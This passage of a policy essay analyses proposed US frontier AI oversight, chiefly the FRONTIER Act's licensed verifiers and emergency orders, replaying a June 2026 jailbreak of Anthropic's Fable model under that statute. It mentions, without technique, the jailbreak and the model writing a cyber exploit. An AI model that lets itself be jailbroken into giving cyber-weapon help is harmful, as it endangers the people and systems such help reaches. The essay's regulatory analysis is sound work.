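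The Senate has made less progress on a bipartisan bill. In September negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released her own principles, which include federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

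Anthropic had also been circulating a confidential bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reported that month that, under the bill, evaluators would need no licence and the government could block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a passage that would have overridden some state laws.

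### Licensed verifiers

The July text of the FRONTIER Act is the most detailed public version of these ideas. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model. Developers that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would have to publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department.

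The verifier would see unredacted records and have access to staff and systems. It would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions were adequate. The developer would have to publish the report and explain any cuts. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce.

Fathom, a group that campaigns for this system, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite a law. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, says verifiers would be "accountable for real-world outcomes". But the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct, so the main penalty for careless work would be losing the licence. The largest developers would also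 choose their own verifiers, as the factories in Gujarat once chose their pollution auditors. The bill tells the regulator to write conflict-of-interest rules, which would help, but it does not assign verifiers at random or pay them from a common fund.

The office that is supposed to license them looks weak. The June draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year for three years and let it pay experts above the normal government scale. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the July bill does not mention CAISI. The bill gives the work to a new under secretary, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint without a Senate vote, and sets aside no money. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the main rules and could raise the computing threshold but never lower it, although better algorithms will require lower thresholds.

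| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | Rasser's agency | FRONTIER Act, July text | Leaked Anthropic bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the model | The office and experts it appoints | The institute, if the company agrees | The agency and accredited evaluators | A licensed verifier | Evaluators without a licence |
| Who decides | European Commission | The company | The agency | Secretary of Commerce | A court |
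| Legal test | Compliance with the AI Act, including its rules on systemic risk | None | For Congress to write | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Remedies | Fines, safeguards, removal from the EU market | Advice | From a patch to an emergency order | Suspension or narrower limits, for 45 or 90 days at a time | Blocking the model |
| Appeal | EU courts | No decision to appeal | US courts | A hearing, then a federal court once the order is final | The government must persuade a judge first |
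| What the public learns | Which models pose systemic risk | Selected research and test results | Unclassified findings | Redacted assessments and final orders | Probably the court record |

### The June jailbreak under a statute

Suppose the July text of the FRONTIER Act had been in force on 12 June 2026, when word of Amazon's jailbreak reached the cabinet. Anthropic would almost certainly have counted as one of the largest developers, so it would already have had a licensed verifier. The under secretary could have sent Amazon's report to the verifier and ordered an immediate assessment.

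Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would still have made the decision, but he would have needed at least a preliminary view that Fable posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines such a risk as a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do something specific, such as giving help with a cyber weapon that is "not publicly available".

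Anthropic's best evidence was that weaker models, including a Chinese one, could write the same exploit. If help from those models counts as publicly available, Lutnick had no case. Whether it counts is debatable, because another clause of the bill excludes information only if people can find it from a source "other than a foundation model". That suggests the drafters did not want to excuse a model because other models could do the same. Anthropic could more easily have shown that a few minor, known flaws were unlikely to cause a billion dollars of damage.

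If Lutnick had issued a provisional order, he would have had to describe the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. His actual letter gave no details of the danger. He would also have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless he explained in writing why there was no time. The bill sets no minimum notice period, so the 90 minutes that people close to Anthropic described might have been enough. He could have chosen a narrower restriction, such as letting Fable stay online once a better classifier was in place. He could still have singled out foreigners, because the bill allows orders about "categories of persons".

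Congress would have received a copy by 15 June. Anthropic would have had until 22 June to ask for a hearing, at which the government would have had to show its evidence. If the company had asked on the first day, Lutnick would have had to rule by 12 July, and the provisional order would have ended a week later at the latest. Without a hearing, it would have ended on 27 July. To keep Fable restricted longer, he would have needed a final order, based on a full written finding and lasting 90 days unless he renewed it with a new one.

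Except on constitutional grounds, the July text bars judges from reviewing a provisional order until a final one follows. The real shutdown lasted 18 days, so under the bill it could have begun and ended without any judge being able to rule on whether it met the bill's test. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued on 23 June, could not have brought its claim that the order exceeded the export laws. The public would not have seen the provisional order, although Lutnick would have had to publish his reasons for lifting it.

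The bill also makes this procedure the only lawful way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out another improvised export order on those grounds. But Lutnick's letter cited a rule on foreign military intelligence, so he might have argued that he was acting for a different reason.

Rasser's agency would have begun by checking the claim. Its staff would have tested Fable before release, and they would have had until the evening of 15 June to say whether the jailbreak was real and how serious it was. They could probably have found out in a day or two whether weaker models could do the same tasks. If so, the likely remedy would have been a patch and some monitoring, with Fable still online. If they had instead confirmed the more alarming report, that six companies had unlocked the full abilities of Mythos, they could have restricted the model at once.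 However, attackers might have had up to three days to use the jailbreak before anyone acted.

Under Anthropic's leaked bill, officials would have had to persuade a judge. American judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so the process could have been quick. But on 12 June the government mainly had a second-hand warning from another company, and it might well have lost in court.

### Dividing the power

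In the July text, one political appointee issues the order, picks the hearing officer and rules on the company's objections. Leicht considers the FRONTIER Act the best idea in this Congress, but he would spread power over AI more widely, dividing it between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between the government and outsiders.

Leicht expects the government to take more control of AI whatever its critics say, because the dangers are real and frightened officials will act. He therefore wants arrangements that make the next overreach less tempting. While a civilian agency is involved, Congress can monitor and correct what happens. A law would also make officials more reluctant to act alone. He accepts that waiting might produce a better bill, but thinks too much power would pass to the executive in the meantime. Congress also tends to give away more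 power when it legislates in a crisis, as it did with the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001.

Some officials want to delegate part of AI regulation. In August a Lawfare podcast discussed a White House plan for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. The firms FINRA oversees fund it. An AI version could hire experts faster than the government can, but AI companies would have a good deal of influence over it.

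Leicht also supports an accident investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board. Congress first placed that board inside the Department of Transportation, then made it fully independent in 1975 so that it could criticise the department freely. This removed a conflict of interest like the one at the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted reactors and judged their safety. Manufacturers and airlines help the board collect facts but do not write its conclusions. Nobody can use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so companies have less reason to hide information from it.

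OpenAI did not give METR and Redwood access to the main model in the Hugging Face hack. An AI investigator with subpoena power could have demanded that access and published its report without OpenAI's consent. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, developers would report serious incidents in confidence to the under secretary, who would give Congress only anonymous annual totals. Other companies would find it hard to learn from these totals.

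An investigator also depends on accidents being reported. LawAI explains that the EU's definition of a serious incident was a poor fit for frontier models, since a break-in that caused no physical damage might not count as one. The Commission now reads the definition to include serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model. Because an investigator works only after something has gone wrong, it can complement a regulator but not replace one.

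### Capture and delay

In the R Street Institute's essay against government control of AI, Adam Thierer sees competition as a process of discovery, in which many firms try different ideas and customers show which ones work. He argues that politics replaces this process once officials decide which firms and technical solutions deserve support. He mainly argues against government ownership, but the objection applies to any system in which a company needs permission from one central office. Established firms learn to influence the office while newcomers wait. Thierer prefers rules that apply to every industry.

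Some good historical examples support his view. The Civil Aeronautics Board once decided which airlines could fly between American cities. From 1950 to 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled services and approved none of them. Congress ended the system in 1978.

The objection is strongest against the MONITOR Act and Rasser's 30-day review, which would delay every frontier release. Rasser replies that the review would mostly run alongside tests that companies already do, and that a known delay is less damaging than a sudden shutdown. The FRONTIER Act's July text has no approval stage and would hardly affect a start-up with a new idea. Most of its duties fall on what one sponsor, Representative Scott Franklin, called "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to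 set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Rasser's main answer is that the present system is already captured. In June a company that competes with Anthropic reported privately to a cabinet secretary, and officials acted on the report in private. He proposes staggered terms for the agency's leaders, limits on moving between the agency and industry, public money instead of company fees, and a date on which the agency closes unless Congress renews it. He says these protections would make the risk of capture strictly lower than it is now. That claim is too strong, because improvised orders have affected only a few releases so far, whereas a captured agency could distort every release for decades, as the airline board did with routes.

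But the United States does not now have Thierer's alternative, in which no central office decides. Ten days after President Trump signed an order disclaiming any mandatory licence, his administration imposed one on Anthropic. This month the White House's AI task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report, although Congress has passed no law requiring them to.
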